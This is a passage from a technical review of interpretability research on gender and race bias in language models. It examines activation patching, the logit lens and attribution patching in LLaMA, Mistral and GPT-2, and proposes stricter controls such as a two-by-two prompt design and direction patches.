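Tokenization may partly explain why the patch worked less often in LLaMA-2-7B, but it probably isn't the only reason. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a quarter of LLaMA-3's, so it splits more professions into several tokens. Mistral-7B-v0.3 has a vocabulary barely larger than LLaMA-2's, yet the patch worked almost as often in Mistral as in LLaMA-3.

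### Reading a preference layer by layer

Between the profession and the prediction, a preference has to build up somewhere, and researchers often look for it with the logit lens. To produce its scores, a model normalises the residual stream after the last layer and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every vocabulary item. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer $\ell$:

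$$\text{logits}^{\ell} = W_U \, \text{norm}(x^{\ell})$$

Applying the lens at "that" gives scores for "he" and "she" after each layer, which show where the difference between them moves away from zero. Geva and colleagues measured their attributes rate by applying the lens at the subject of a sentence, where it gives a list of related words. Prakash and Lee had used the lens a year earlier, in *Layered Bias* (2023), to follow bias through the layers of OPT, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models.

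The logit lens assumes that early layers already use the same directions for words as the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it failed to give plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families. Even where it seems to work, the representation of a feature can drift from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this drift by training a small translation step for every layer. Because that step is trained, the tuned lens has the same weakness as probes.

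For the stereotype account, the lens is most useful for showing by which layer information has arrived. If "he" starts to score higher than "she" at "that" in a certain layer, information about the profession must have reached that position by then. The lens can't show which component moved it there. If no gendered words appear at "doctor", the model may still have derived "male", since the feature may not yet align with the direction of any particular word.

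### Ranking 1,024 heads

To test the copying step, Prakash and Lee needed to know which attention heads to patch. Each of the three models has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of 32 layers, so patching every head separately on all 825 prompts would take 844,800 runs per model. They instead used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every head without running a patch for each one.

Write $M$ for the logit difference between "he" and "she", $a$ for a head's output on the doctor prompt, and $a'$ for its output on the donor prompt. Attribution patching replaces the true effect of the swap with a straight-line estimate:

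$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \nabla_a M(a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M(a)$ measures how fast the logit difference changes as each coordinate of the head's output changes. One backward pass computes the gradients for all heads, so two forward passes and one backward pass give all 1,024 estimates for a prompt. Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times for GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt.

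The estimate is good if $M$ follows a nearly straight line between $a$ and $a'$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf{T}} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the line bends. Take an invented head for which the gradient predicts a shift of −0.8 while the bend contributes +0.6. The true effect is then about −0.2, a quarter of the estimate. Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the two terms, here 0.75, as a warning score, and correct suspicious estimates by computing the bend directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the correction that moves along the line in five steps cut the error by up to 82%. Most of the bend came from the network downstream of the patched component. In the three models they compared, it exceeded the component's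 own curvature by a factor of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

Nanda considers the approximation decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream, so Prakash and Lee apply it where it should work best. But for connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates correlate only weakly with true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and are on average about twice as large as those effects. On GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error, so a ranking may be sound for most heads and still badly misplace a few.

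Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe how important heads can drop out of the ranking. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one word, a small change hardly alters its attention weights and the gradient is close to zero, even though a full swap could redirect the head to another word. Such misses do more harm to a shortlist than false alarms, because follow-up patching will expose a head that doesn't belong on the list but isn't run on heads that were left off.

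### Patching half of the attention layers

Prakash and Lee followed up their ranking with real patches. Patching single top-ranked heads had no effect. Patching the whole attention layers that contained the 90 highest-ranked heads reversed the pronoun preference in 70 to 85% of samples, depending on the model and the range of layers.

The second patch covers 15 to 18 layers, or 480 to 576 heads, which is about half the heads in the model and far more than the shortlist contains. The ranking also does little to narrow down the choice of layers, because 90 heads drawn at random from the lowest 18 layers would usually include at least one from every layer. So the experiment comes close to patching all attention in the lower and middle layers.

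A patch on this scale has to succeed to some extent because of how transformers work. Suppose someone replaced the attention outputs at the final word, "that", with those from the donor run in all 32 layers. The embedding of "that" is the same in both prompts, and each MLP layer's output depends only on the vector at its own position. The residual stream at "that" would therefore match the donor run exactly, and the model would produce the donor's scores. The reversal rate would be 100% wherever the donor prompt favours the other pronoun, regardless of where gender comes from.

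The 70 to 85% implies that much of the information that decides the pronoun has moved towards the end of the sentence by the middle of the network. The layers outside the patch can still read from the original profession, but in most samples this wasn't enough to keep the original pronoun. Geva and colleagues located the extraction of facts in middle and upper layers, so pronoun information may move somewhat earlier than factual information does.

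The experiment leaves open whether the heads copy "male" or copy "doctor", which later layers then turn into a pronoun. Nanda makes the same point about a well-studied task in GPT-2 small, where the correct continuation of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary". Patching shows that information about the second "John" moves to the final position around layers 7 and 8. This information could be that the name is a repeat, or it could be the name itself, which later heads would then avoid. The patching results would look the same in both cases, so researchers needed other experiments to tell which was right.

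Before calling particular heads "copying heads", one would want to show that a much smaller set shifts the pronoun prediction, and to compare it with equally large sets of low-ranked heads from the same layers. If the low-ranked heads had as much effect, there would be no reason to single out the high-ranked ones.

### Why single heads had no effect

One possible reason is that other heads compensate for the patched head. Prakash and Lee suggest that comparing debiased models with the originals might help explain this. A more direct test would be to patch a top-ranked head while holding all later heads at their original outputs, much as Cai and colleagues froze the MLP layers. If patching changed the pronoun prediction only when the later heads were frozen, compensation would be the likely cause.

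There are simpler explanations. The information could be spread thinly across heads. If 90 heads contributed equally to a shift of 2.0 in the logit difference, each would contribute about 0.02, which is too little to show up in a count of reversals. The top heads could also be ranked wrongly, for the reasons above. Or the patched heads could matter only in combination. Attribution scores can be added for heads in the same layer, but not for a head in layer 7 and another in layer 8, because the second head's output depends on the first's.

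*Bias A-head?* seems at first to contradict the picture of a widely spread effect. Yang and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a factor $m$, normally 1, and computed how quickly a bias measure $L$ changes with it:

$$b = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}$$

A head with a positive score $b$ adds to the bias. The calculation is closely related to attribution patching, but it silences a head instead of substituting a donor word. It has the same weakness, because it estimates the effect of a large change, switching a head off, from a slope that describes only tiny changes. Most of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small scored close to zero, and a few scored much higher. Yang and colleagues infer that a small set of heads encodes most of the bias. They repeated the scoring on LLaMA-2-7B.

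They also checked the result on Reddit text, using pairs of sentences such as "women are emotional" and "men are emotional". In 500 GPT-2 examples, heads with positive scores attended significantly more to the gendered word in the stereotyped version than in the reversed one, while heads with negative scores showed no significant difference. This supports the scores for the two groups of heads, though not for any single head.

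But the two studies measure different things. Yang and colleagues' bias measure compares the final-layer vectors of words such as "doctor" and "he" and doesn't involve predicting a pronoun, so a head could matter for one and not for the other. Yang and colleagues also found high-scoring heads in all layers, which fits Prakash and Lee's result better than the phrase "small set" suggests. Some heads had clearly negative scores, meaning that removing them would increase bias. When Prakash and Lee patch an entire attention layer, they replace heads of both kinds, so the reversal rate reflects only their net effect.

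*Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, published in 2025, comes closer to an independent check, although it doesn't replicate the profession experiments. It searches GPT-2 and Llama 2 for the connections between components that produce biased output, and finds them highly concentrated, often in a small subset of layers. If this held for pronouns after occupations, patching a few attention layers should be enough to change the preference, but patching 15 to 18 layers at once can't show whether it is.

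### MLP layers from layer 21 upwards

Patching the MLP layers from layer 21 up changed almost nothing. This is consistent with the account that the highest MLP layers strengthen a preference that lower layers have already formed.

This result seems harder to reconcile with Limisiewicz and colleagues, who found clear effects of MLP layers 18 to 25 at the last token of LLaMA-7B, which also has 32 layers. Part of the conflict may come from the measures. For example, if the top MLP layers contribute 0.5 to a logit difference of 2.0 on a doctor prompt and −0.5 on a nanny prompt, swapping their outputs lowers the doctor prompt's difference from 2.0 to 1.0. "He" is still ahead, so no reversal occurs. Limisiewicz and colleagues would have detected such a contribution because they measured the size of the gap in a run corrupted by noise. Layers 18 to 20 also fall outside the patched range, and the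 later models may differ from the first LLaMA.

A null result would be less informative if the patch were at the profession's position. By layer 21, attention has had twenty layers to carry information from that position to others, so even a complete change there might come too late to affect the pronoun.

### Does the patch change gender or the whole word?

If early MLP layers add a separate feature "male", then exchanging it for "female" should turn a male doctor into a female doctor. If the patch replaces most of the model's information about the word, the doctor should turn into something like a nanny. Prakash and Lee checked this by having the patched models continue the text and judging whether 20 generations per model still fitted the profession.

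| Model | Profession retained after MLP patch | Pronoun switched after MLP patch | Profession retained after attention patch | Pronoun switched after attention patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 40% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 75% | 80% | 25% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

After the MLP patch, most generations retained the profession in LLaMA-2-7B (15 of 20) and, narrowly, in Mistral (11 of 20), but not in LLaMA-3-8B (8 of 20), the model with the highest rate of reversals. After the attention patch, LLaMA-2-7B retained the profession in only 5 of 20 generations. These results only partly support the paper's statement that most generations retained the profession.

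These samples are small, so the differences between models may be partly chance. A 95% confidence interval around 8 out of 20 runs from about 19% to 64%. The generations also can't be a random draw from all prompts, and probably come from ones where the patch had already succeeded. A patch that works on 75% of prompts has about a 0.3% chance of working on 20 random ones in a row, yet LLaMA-3-8B has 100% in the table.

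Prakash and Lee counted a text as a loss if it was nonsense or had no clear link to the profession, so the low figures don't mean that information about the profession was lost in all the remaining texts. Many ordinary continuations would also fail by that standard. For example, the unpatched LLaMA-3-8B continues "The golfer said that" with "he was not aware of the incident", which has nothing to do with golf. Interpreting the 40% would require the corresponding rate for unpatched text, which the tables don't give.

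Patching attention in LLaMA-3-8B had varied effects across four published examples. In the cleanest one, the only change is that the jogger who ran "because he was afraid of the dog" now ran "because she was afraid of the dog". In another, the cosmetologist keeps the job title but becomes "he" and "a former member of the Russian army". The most telling example is the lawyer, who originally wishes that the judge would be less harsh on a client, but after the patch wishes that "the child would be able to see the child's mother". The donor word for male professions was "nanny", so the patch may have transferred the word's meaning along with its gender. However, a lawyer in a custody case might express the same wish, so this example alone can't establish that.

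The completions keep the profession after patching, but this is weaker evidence for a separate gender feature than it seems. The word "doctor" remains in the prompt, and the patch doesn't change its embedding. The model can recover the occupation from that embedding while it generates text, even if the five patched MLP outputs thoroughly mixed occupation and gender.

Smaller interventions can separate the two better. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, used sparse autoencoders to find individual features in Google's Gemma-2-9B and switched off only those they had linked to bias. This reduced bias without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups. So at least in that model, some of what drives stereotyped output can be removed on its own. The patch of five whole MLP layers swaps hundreds or thousands of such features at once, so it can't show whether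 swapping the one for gender would have been enough.

### The missing control

A control patch would help separate gender from the other information a word carries. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why such a control is useful. It tests claims about what attention heads do in several models, including instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are close relatives of two of the models here. Its tasks are different, though, and cover arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

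Quirke first looked for heads that a task needs, checked that task information was readable from them, and tested whether restoring their activations repaired the damage from removing them. He then moved the activations into a prompt that asked for a different computation. One head in the Qwen model did well on the earlier tests, with restoration repairing 82% of the damage. Moving its activations from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338. Without the control, the head would have appeared to carry the addition operation, when it had carried over general context.

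None of the heads Quirke tested produced a clean transfer. He notes that the full test covered about 8 of 15 model-task combinations, and that his positive controls don't show that the method would have detected a transferable state in these heads if one existed. He also didn't test MLP layers.

Prakash and Lee already patch activations from one prompt into another, so they attempt the hardest of Quirke's four tests, and the pronoun does change. A matching control would use a donor with the same gender association but a different job. Early MLP outputs from "wrestler" should leave the preference for "he" after "doctor" roughly intact, while outputs from "nanny" should reverse it. If "wrestler" also weakened the preference considerably, some of the reversals would come from disrupting the model's processing of "doctor" rather than from replacing "male" with "female". The opposite control would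 change the gender but keep the job, for example by patching "actress" into "actor". A reversal there would show that early MLP outputs can carry gender without a change of occupation. However, "actress" is female by definition, and the model might derive that kind of gender differently from the kind it associates with "nurse".

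## The prompt "Washing the dishes is the duty of the"

Pronouns are a poor test of the combination step because "he" is little more than the feature "male" in subject form. Prakash and Lee also examined the prompt "Washing the dishes is the duty of the", for which LLaMA-3-8B favours nouns such as "wife". A wife is female, married and usually part of a household. If the model first derives these simple features and later combines them into "wife", this prompt could let researchers observe the two steps separately.

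In the feature map, "Washing the dishes" produces two features, "household" and "woman". These combine with the grammar of the sentence, which requires a noun after "the", to form the feature "wife". Prakash and Lee tested the map with four experiments, all on this prompt in LLaMA-3-8B. They judged most results by reading the model's top predictions and published no probabilities.

### Swapping in "road" and "car"

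To find out where the model derives "household", they looked for a similar prompt without that feature and chose "Washing the road is the duty of the". The model completes it with words like "people" and "municipality". They copied the MLP output of layer 1 at "road" into the original run at "dishes". The top 20 words had included "wife", "kitchen" and "maid". After the patch they included "residents", "municipality" and "government". Prakash and Lee conclude that the layer 1 MLP derives "household". The argument runs as follows:

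1. The model predicts household words after "dishes" and public bodies after "road".
2. Copying a single MLP output from the "road" run is enough to bring about this change.
3. The feature "household" is what distinguishes the two sets of predictions.
4. Therefore, the layer 1 MLP derives "household".

Steps 1 and 2 are observations. Step 2 is striking because one MLP output outweighed the embedding of "dishes", which remains in the residual stream. Step 3 is weak because roads differ from dishes in several ways. They are public, large and outdoors, and few people think of washing them as women's work. The patch may have changed any or all of these features, so "woman" could have disappeared along with "household". Step 4 also needs evidence that the feature was absent before layer 1.

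"Car" is a better replacement than "road" because washing the car is also a household chore. After "Washing the car is the duty of the", the model gives "man" a high probability. When Prakash and Lee copied the layer 1 MLP output from "car" to "dishes", the top words became "owner", "car", "driver" and "man", and "woman" became much less probable. They conclude that the same layer derives "woman".

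The argument depends on gender being the main difference between "dishes" and "car", but the new predictions count against that. "Owner" and "driver" are roles people have in relation to cars, and "car" itself is among the predictions, although the prompt being completed doesn't contain it. The patch must therefore have brought in enough information to identify the object, as one would expect if it replaced "dishes" with "car" and the model derived "man" from "car" later on.

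The feature map also implies that if the patch had turned "woman" into "man" and left "household" and the grammar alone, the model should have predicted "husband". That word isn't among the four Prakash and Lee list, though it may have been in the top 20.

Showing that "household" and "woman" are distinct features would require one patch that removes "household" but keeps "woman", and another that does the reverse. "Road" probably removes both, and it is unclear whether "car" keeps "household". The two experiments therefore locate both features in the same MLP output but do not show that they are separate.

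Running more prompts wouldn't be enough to fix this. *It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of how gender-associated wording affects a model's output, patched each of 28 layers on 1,034 pairs of prompts and measured the change in the output distribution by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average divergence was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7 and fell to 5.4 by layer 22. The study concludes that the early layers contain concrete representations of the wording. But patching layers this early is close to changing the input itself, so the large effects fit the rival accounts too.

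### Removing the final "the"

In the third experiment, which concerns the combination step, Prakash and Lee shortened the prompt to "Washing the dishes is the duty of". "Woman" and "women" still had a high probability, but "wife" became much less likely. They then took the MLP outputs of layers 4 to 15 at the last token of the full prompt and patched them in, presumably to the run on the shortened prompt. This brought "wife" into the top ten. They infer that these layers are crucial in deriving "wife" from "woman" and grammar.

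Of the four experiments, only this one changes the grammar while keeping the association with "dishes" fixed. It shows that the choice between "woman" and "wife" depends on grammar. However, any model that has learned English should behave this way, because "the duty of women" is a normal phrase and "the duty of wife" is not. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the model arrives at "wife".

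The argument depends on the patch, whose success has at least two possible explanations. The MLP outputs at "the" might contain a complete "wife" feature, as the map suggests. Or they might contain only the information that a singular noun comes next, while other components already favour words related to women and households. "Wife" would then become more likely because it is a singular noun related to both, without layers 4 to 15 having combined anything.

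Patching the same MLP outputs from "Washing the car is the duty of the" into the shortened "dishes" prompt could distinguish the two explanations. If the outputs contain only grammar, the probability of "wife" should rise just as before, but if they contain the result of a combination, the model should shift towards "man", "owner" or "husband".

The word "crucial" also overstates the result, because this patch tests only sufficiency. Testing necessity would require disrupting these layers in the full prompt and seeing whether "wife" disappears. Prakash and Lee also tested a different combination from the one they drew. Their diagram shows "household" as a component of "wife", but the experiment deals only with "woman" and grammar.

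### Patching attention from "dishes"

In the last experiment, Prakash and Lee used attribution patching to find the 100 attention heads, up to layer 20, that seemed most important for copying information from "dishes". Patching these heads produced a logit reversal, but Prakash and Lee don't say which two words changed places or which prompt supplied the activations. A natural guess is that the words were "woman" and "man" and that the activations came from a prompt with "car".

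The inference is that these heads copy the features "household" and "woman" to the end of the sentence. But as with the profession prompts, the heads could equally be copying the word itself, and a large enough attention patch should change the prediction whichever explanation is correct. It is also unclear whether the patch covered 100 separate heads or all the layers that contain them. On the profession prompts, only patches of whole layers had worked. If 100 heads were enough here, that notable difference would deserve its own experiment.

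### A defence of the early-layer claim

Prakash and Lee could answer that replacing the word and replacing its features are much the same at this depth. The patch kept the embedding of "dishes" and replaced only what the layer 1 MLP had added to it. As with names in factual recall, the MLP output for "car" may be a bundle of attributes that includes "owner", "driver" and "man". If so, the appearance of "car" among the predictions doesn't count against their interpretation. A patch that only damaged the model would also probably not have produced sensible words for roads in one case and for cars in the other.

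The patching result is good evidence for the claim about location, because a late layer that looked up the gender of "dishes" from its embedding alone should have kept predicting "wife" after the patch. But the result doesn't support the claim about combination, which requires "household" and "woman" to exist separately before they are combined. The bundle is also still an assumption, because the MLP output could encode only "car", and later layers could work out "man" from that.

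Prakash and Lee recommend reducing the stereotype by targeting the association between "dishes" and "woman". If that association isn't separate from the rest of what the layer adds, weakening it would also damage the model's other information about dishes.

### A two-by-two set of prompts

Because a patch traces whatever differs between the two prompts, a stricter test would vary the two features independently. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) does something similar for multiple-choice questions by using two kinds of counterfactual, one that changes the symbol of the correct answer and one that changes its content. For the dishes prompt, the corresponding design has four kinds of object in the sentence "Washing the ___ is the duty of the":

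| | Stereotypically women's work | Stereotypically men's work |
|---|---|---|
| At home | dishes | car |
| At a workplace | patients | trucks |

Each cell would need many words because any single word has other properties, such as patients being people or trucks being large. Researchers would also need to check that the associations in the table hold for the model. They could then measure gender as the logit of "woman" minus that of "man", and household as the logit of "family" minus that of "staff", since "family" and "staff" are not gendered words.

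Even this design would not be enough with whole-layer patches. Copying the entire MLP output from "car" to "dishes" should change the gender and keep the household under either account, because that is what the word "car" would do. The patch has to be narrower than a word. Let $\bar a$ be the average layer 1 MLP output at the object for each cell. A candidate direction for gender is

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar a_{\text{dishes}} + \bar a_{\text{patients}}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar a_{\text{car}} + \bar a_{\text{trucks}}\big)$$

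Each half contains one set of home words and one set of workplace words, so the average difference between home and workplace cancels out. The household direction comes from the same averages, with "dishes" and "car" on one side and "patients" and "trucks" on the other.

Patching along a direction changes an activation only in that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write the operation as

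$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v^{\mathsf T}a' - v^{\mathsf T}a)\,v$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ the donor's, and $v$ the direction, scaled to length 1. Everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

The following logits are invented. They show what each account would predict for patches into the "dishes" run if the researchers had computed the directions from other words and held out "dishes", "car" and "patients" for testing.

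| Patch (invented logits) | Separate features: woman − man | Separate features: family − staff | Word replacement: woman − man | Word replacement: family − staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Whole output from "car" | −1.4 | 1.3 | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| Whole output from "patients" | 1.8 | −1.6 | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| Gender direction from "car" | −1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Household direction from "patients" | 1.9 | −1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

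The direction patches can distinguish the two accounts, whereas the whole-output patches give the same results under both. If the MLP writes a gender feature that many words share, a direction computed from other words should work for "dishes" and leave the household measure nearly unchanged. If it writes only a separate code for each word, there is no shared direction, and the patch should have little effect.

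Patching the gender direction could also move both measures substantially, which would be an intermediate result. The model might then have a single feature, something like "housewife's work", instead of the two in the map, but it would still derive that feature in an early layer.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around the same idea. Its "Cause" score is the share of cases in which patching a feature changes the attribute it should encode, and its "Iso" score is the share in which other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. For example, patching the continent feature from Tokyo into Paris should move Paris from Europe to Asia, but people in Paris should still speak French. Prakash and Lee measured something like Cause for "woman" but did not measure anything like Iso. An Iso test for the dishes patch could check whether the patch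 changes the model's answer about which room the dishes belong in.

The benchmark includes 799 occupations, each with a duty, industry, work location and gender bias, so its design would also suit "doctor" and "nurse". Huang and colleagues warn that a model may not represent two attributes separately. If the method fails to separate "woman" from "household", that could therefore be a finding about the model as well as a shortcoming of the method.

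### When a direction works for the wrong reason

Narrow patches have a pitfall that whole-layer patches don't share. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate it with a toy network. For an input $x$, its three hidden units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is

$$0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third passes the signal from the input to the output.

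Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch in the activations for the input 5 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to succeed completely even though $h_3$ still has the value 1. This happens because the difference between the two inputs along $h_1$ has activated the dormant unit $h_2$, which plays no part in the network's normal operation.

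Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with the names John and Mary. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, between the matrices $W_I$ and $W_F$. Such directions are easy to find there because $W_F$ maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero. Patching along the trained direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part that $W_F$ maps to zero. Patching the whole hidden activation increased the difference by 8%. For a direction trained in the residual stream, the same check lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

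Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the training method, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the check would also reject good explanations. In the toy network, they take the direction of $h_3$, which everyone accepts as genuine, and keep only the part that affects the output. Patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

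That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires scaling the vector back to length 1, which gives 5 again. But the misleading direction between $h_1$ and $h_2$ then also passes the check, because this output responds to only one direction of the hidden layer. The toy network is too simple to show whether the check is reliable.

Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the experiments on real models. The 46.7% reduction changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. A fall in one name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, even though the model's answer would stay the same. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so those directions might not work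 for any other fact.

On the names task they did test on new names and sentences, and they point out that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer. Most worryingly, they could still find an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Whether or not "illusion" is the right word, a method that succeeds on random weights needs further checks before its success counts as evidence about what the trained weights do.

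Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide a check that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the donor's activation and the original one, and $w$ the gradient of the output measure. To a first approximation, patching along a direction $d$ has the effect

$$e(d) \approx (w^{\mathsf T}d)(d^{\mathsf T}\Delta)$$

The effect is large if the two runs differ along $d$ and the output responds to $d$. A direction that mixes two components can meet the first condition through one component and the second through the other. With $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, patching the whole activation has no effect, because the output doesn't respond to the coordinate that changes. Patching along the diagonal still has an effect of ½, and patching along the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −½.

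In general, the effects of directions at right angles add up to the effect of the whole patch. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole patch, the other directions combined must have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that training methods that reward larger effects tend to select such directions. On the CausalGym benchmark, which ranks interpretability methods by the effects of their patches, one of these methods scores a median of two to three times as much as patching the whole activation. They conclude that a larger effect isn't by itself stronger evidence.

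The dishes test could avoid most of these problems. Its directions are computed from averages, so they aren't chosen to produce a large effect, and testing them on new words guards against overfitting. The patch applies to the output of the MLP layer, after $W_F$, so it doesn't involve the dimensions that $W_F$ maps to zero. Researchers should still compare the effect of each direction with that of the whole output from the same donor. In the invented table, the gender direction shifts the first measure by 3.2 and the whole output from "car" shifts it by 3.4. A shift of 6 from the direction alone would have been a warning sign.

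### Whether "wife" needs a combination step

Even if "household" and "woman" are separate features, the model may not need a component that combines them to predict "wife". Suppose "household" adds 3 to the logit of "kitchen" and 2 to that of "wife", while "woman" adds 3 to the logit of "woman" and 2 to that of "wife". If all three words start with equal logits, "wife" ends up with the highest because it gains 4 in total, while the other two gain 3 each. This happens without any part of the network computing a "wife" feature.

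The same question arises for grammar. Let $w$ be 1 if the object suggests a woman and 0 if it doesn't, and let $t$ be 1 if the prompt ends in "the". The logit of "wife" is then

$$L(w, t) = b + \alpha w + \beta t + \gamma wt$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, the combination is additive, and "the" raises "wife" by the same amount whatever the object. If $\gamma$ is positive, it is interactive, and "the" raises "wife" more when the object suggests a woman. Four runs are enough to calculate it:

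$$\gamma = L(1,1) - L(1,0) - L(0,1) + L(0,0)$$

| Logit of "wife" (invented) | "... duty of" | "... duty of the", additive | "... duty of the", interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| dishes | 6.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| car | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| $\gamma$ | | 0 | 2.5 |

Prakash and Lee report on "wife" only for the "dishes" row, where the two cases are identical. The fall in "wife" without "the" is therefore compatible with simple addition. Running the "car" prompt with and without "the" would supply the missing values and would not require a patch.

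Interactions of this kind are common inside language models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports one in GPT-2 small, on the task with two names. Disabling eleven heads together, some of them backups, lowered the model's margin for the right name by 1.30, although the effects of disabling each head alone added up to only 0.67.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use the same contrast of four runs to measure how far a component's effect depends on the rest of the network. This interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are similar and larger when they differ more. It also makes the result depend on the direction of the patch. On Vig and colleagues' gender-bias task in GPT-2 small, they ranked the attention heads once by patching into the original prompt and once by patching into the counterfactual. The two rankings correlated at only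 0.603, compared with 0.996 for grammatical number, where the prompts differ by a single word form. "Dishes" and "road" are far apart in meaning, so Prakash and Lee's patches might have given different results in the opposite direction, from "dishes" into the "road" prompt.

A positive $\gamma$ would still not prove that MLP layers 4 to 15 combine the features, because the normalisation step before the output can create interactions on its own. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how removing one component makes normalisation amplify the others. To test the MLP layers, one could set their outputs at the last token to the same average values in all four runs, so that they can't respond to the object or the grammar. If $\gamma$ then fell close to zero, those layers would probably be combining the features. If it hardly changed,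 the model would be combining them somewhere else.

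## Race, assigned personas and patient gender

If early MLP layers add whatever a model associates with a word, they should do so for "Asian", "black" and "multiple sclerosis" as well as for "doctor" and "dishes". Four studies from 2025 and 2026 help to check this by patching models on assigned personas, styles of phrasing, the ambiguous words "black" and "white", and descriptions of patients. Early layers mattered for personas, phrasing and "black" and "white", but none of those experiments shows that the MLPs in those layers derive the association. For patient descriptions, patching changed gender most effectively in the middle of the network.

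### One word in the system prompt

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a persona in its system prompt, the instructions that precede a user's message. They tested sixteen personas, such as an Asian student and a dumb student. The model answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions under each persona, all from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

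The persona made little difference to accuracy. On average, the correct answer was 0.27 percentage points less probable with negative words such as "dumb" than with positive ones such as "bright". When "good" was changed to "bad", the model lost 272 correct answers and gained 245 others. Many of these answers were probably so close that almost any change of wording could have changed them. For the words about race and colour, Poonia and Jain could not tell whether the differences reflected stereotypes. Their experiment can therefore show where a persona word enters the computation, but it provides little evidence about where a stereotype does.

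For each of ten pairs of personas, the researchers selected the questions that the model answered correctly with the first persona and wrongly with the second. They then copied the output of one layer, at all token positions, from the first run into the second and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose relative to the average logit of the four options. In this 16-layer model, MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects across all ten pairs.

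This resembles derivation followed by copying, but the evidence for derivation at the persona word is weaker than the overall result for layers 1 to 3 suggests. When Poonia and Jain patched MLP outputs only at that word, the first layer had almost the same effect as before, but Lad and colleagues' results suggest that patching this layer is close to replacing the word itself. The effect faded rapidly in the layers above, so layers 2 and 3 must have worked mainly through other positions, such as "student", where attention could already have brought in the persona word.

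Llama-3.2-3B gave similar results. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the first attention layer and MLP layer 18 also had large effects. The attention result fits Choe and colleagues' finding that Qwen models rely on early attention when they recall facts.

Poonia and Jain also infer that some components introduce bias, because patching from a neutral persona into the "Asian" or "White" persona improved the answers. But they selected questions that the model got right with the neutral persona, so the patch was likely to help. The model answered another 227 questions correctly as an Asian student but incorrectly with the neutral persona, and on those the same patch might well have made the answers worse.

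### Direct and total effects

A component can influence the prediction in two ways. Its output remains in the residual stream until the last layer, where it contributes to the logits. It also changes the input to later layers, and therefore their outputs. Ordinary patching measures the total effect, which includes both.

To isolate the direct effect, Poonia and Jain exchanged the component's contribution only at the end of the network, just before the final normalisation:

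$$x_{\text{direct}} = x_{\text{final}} - m^{\ell} + \tilde m^{\ell}$$

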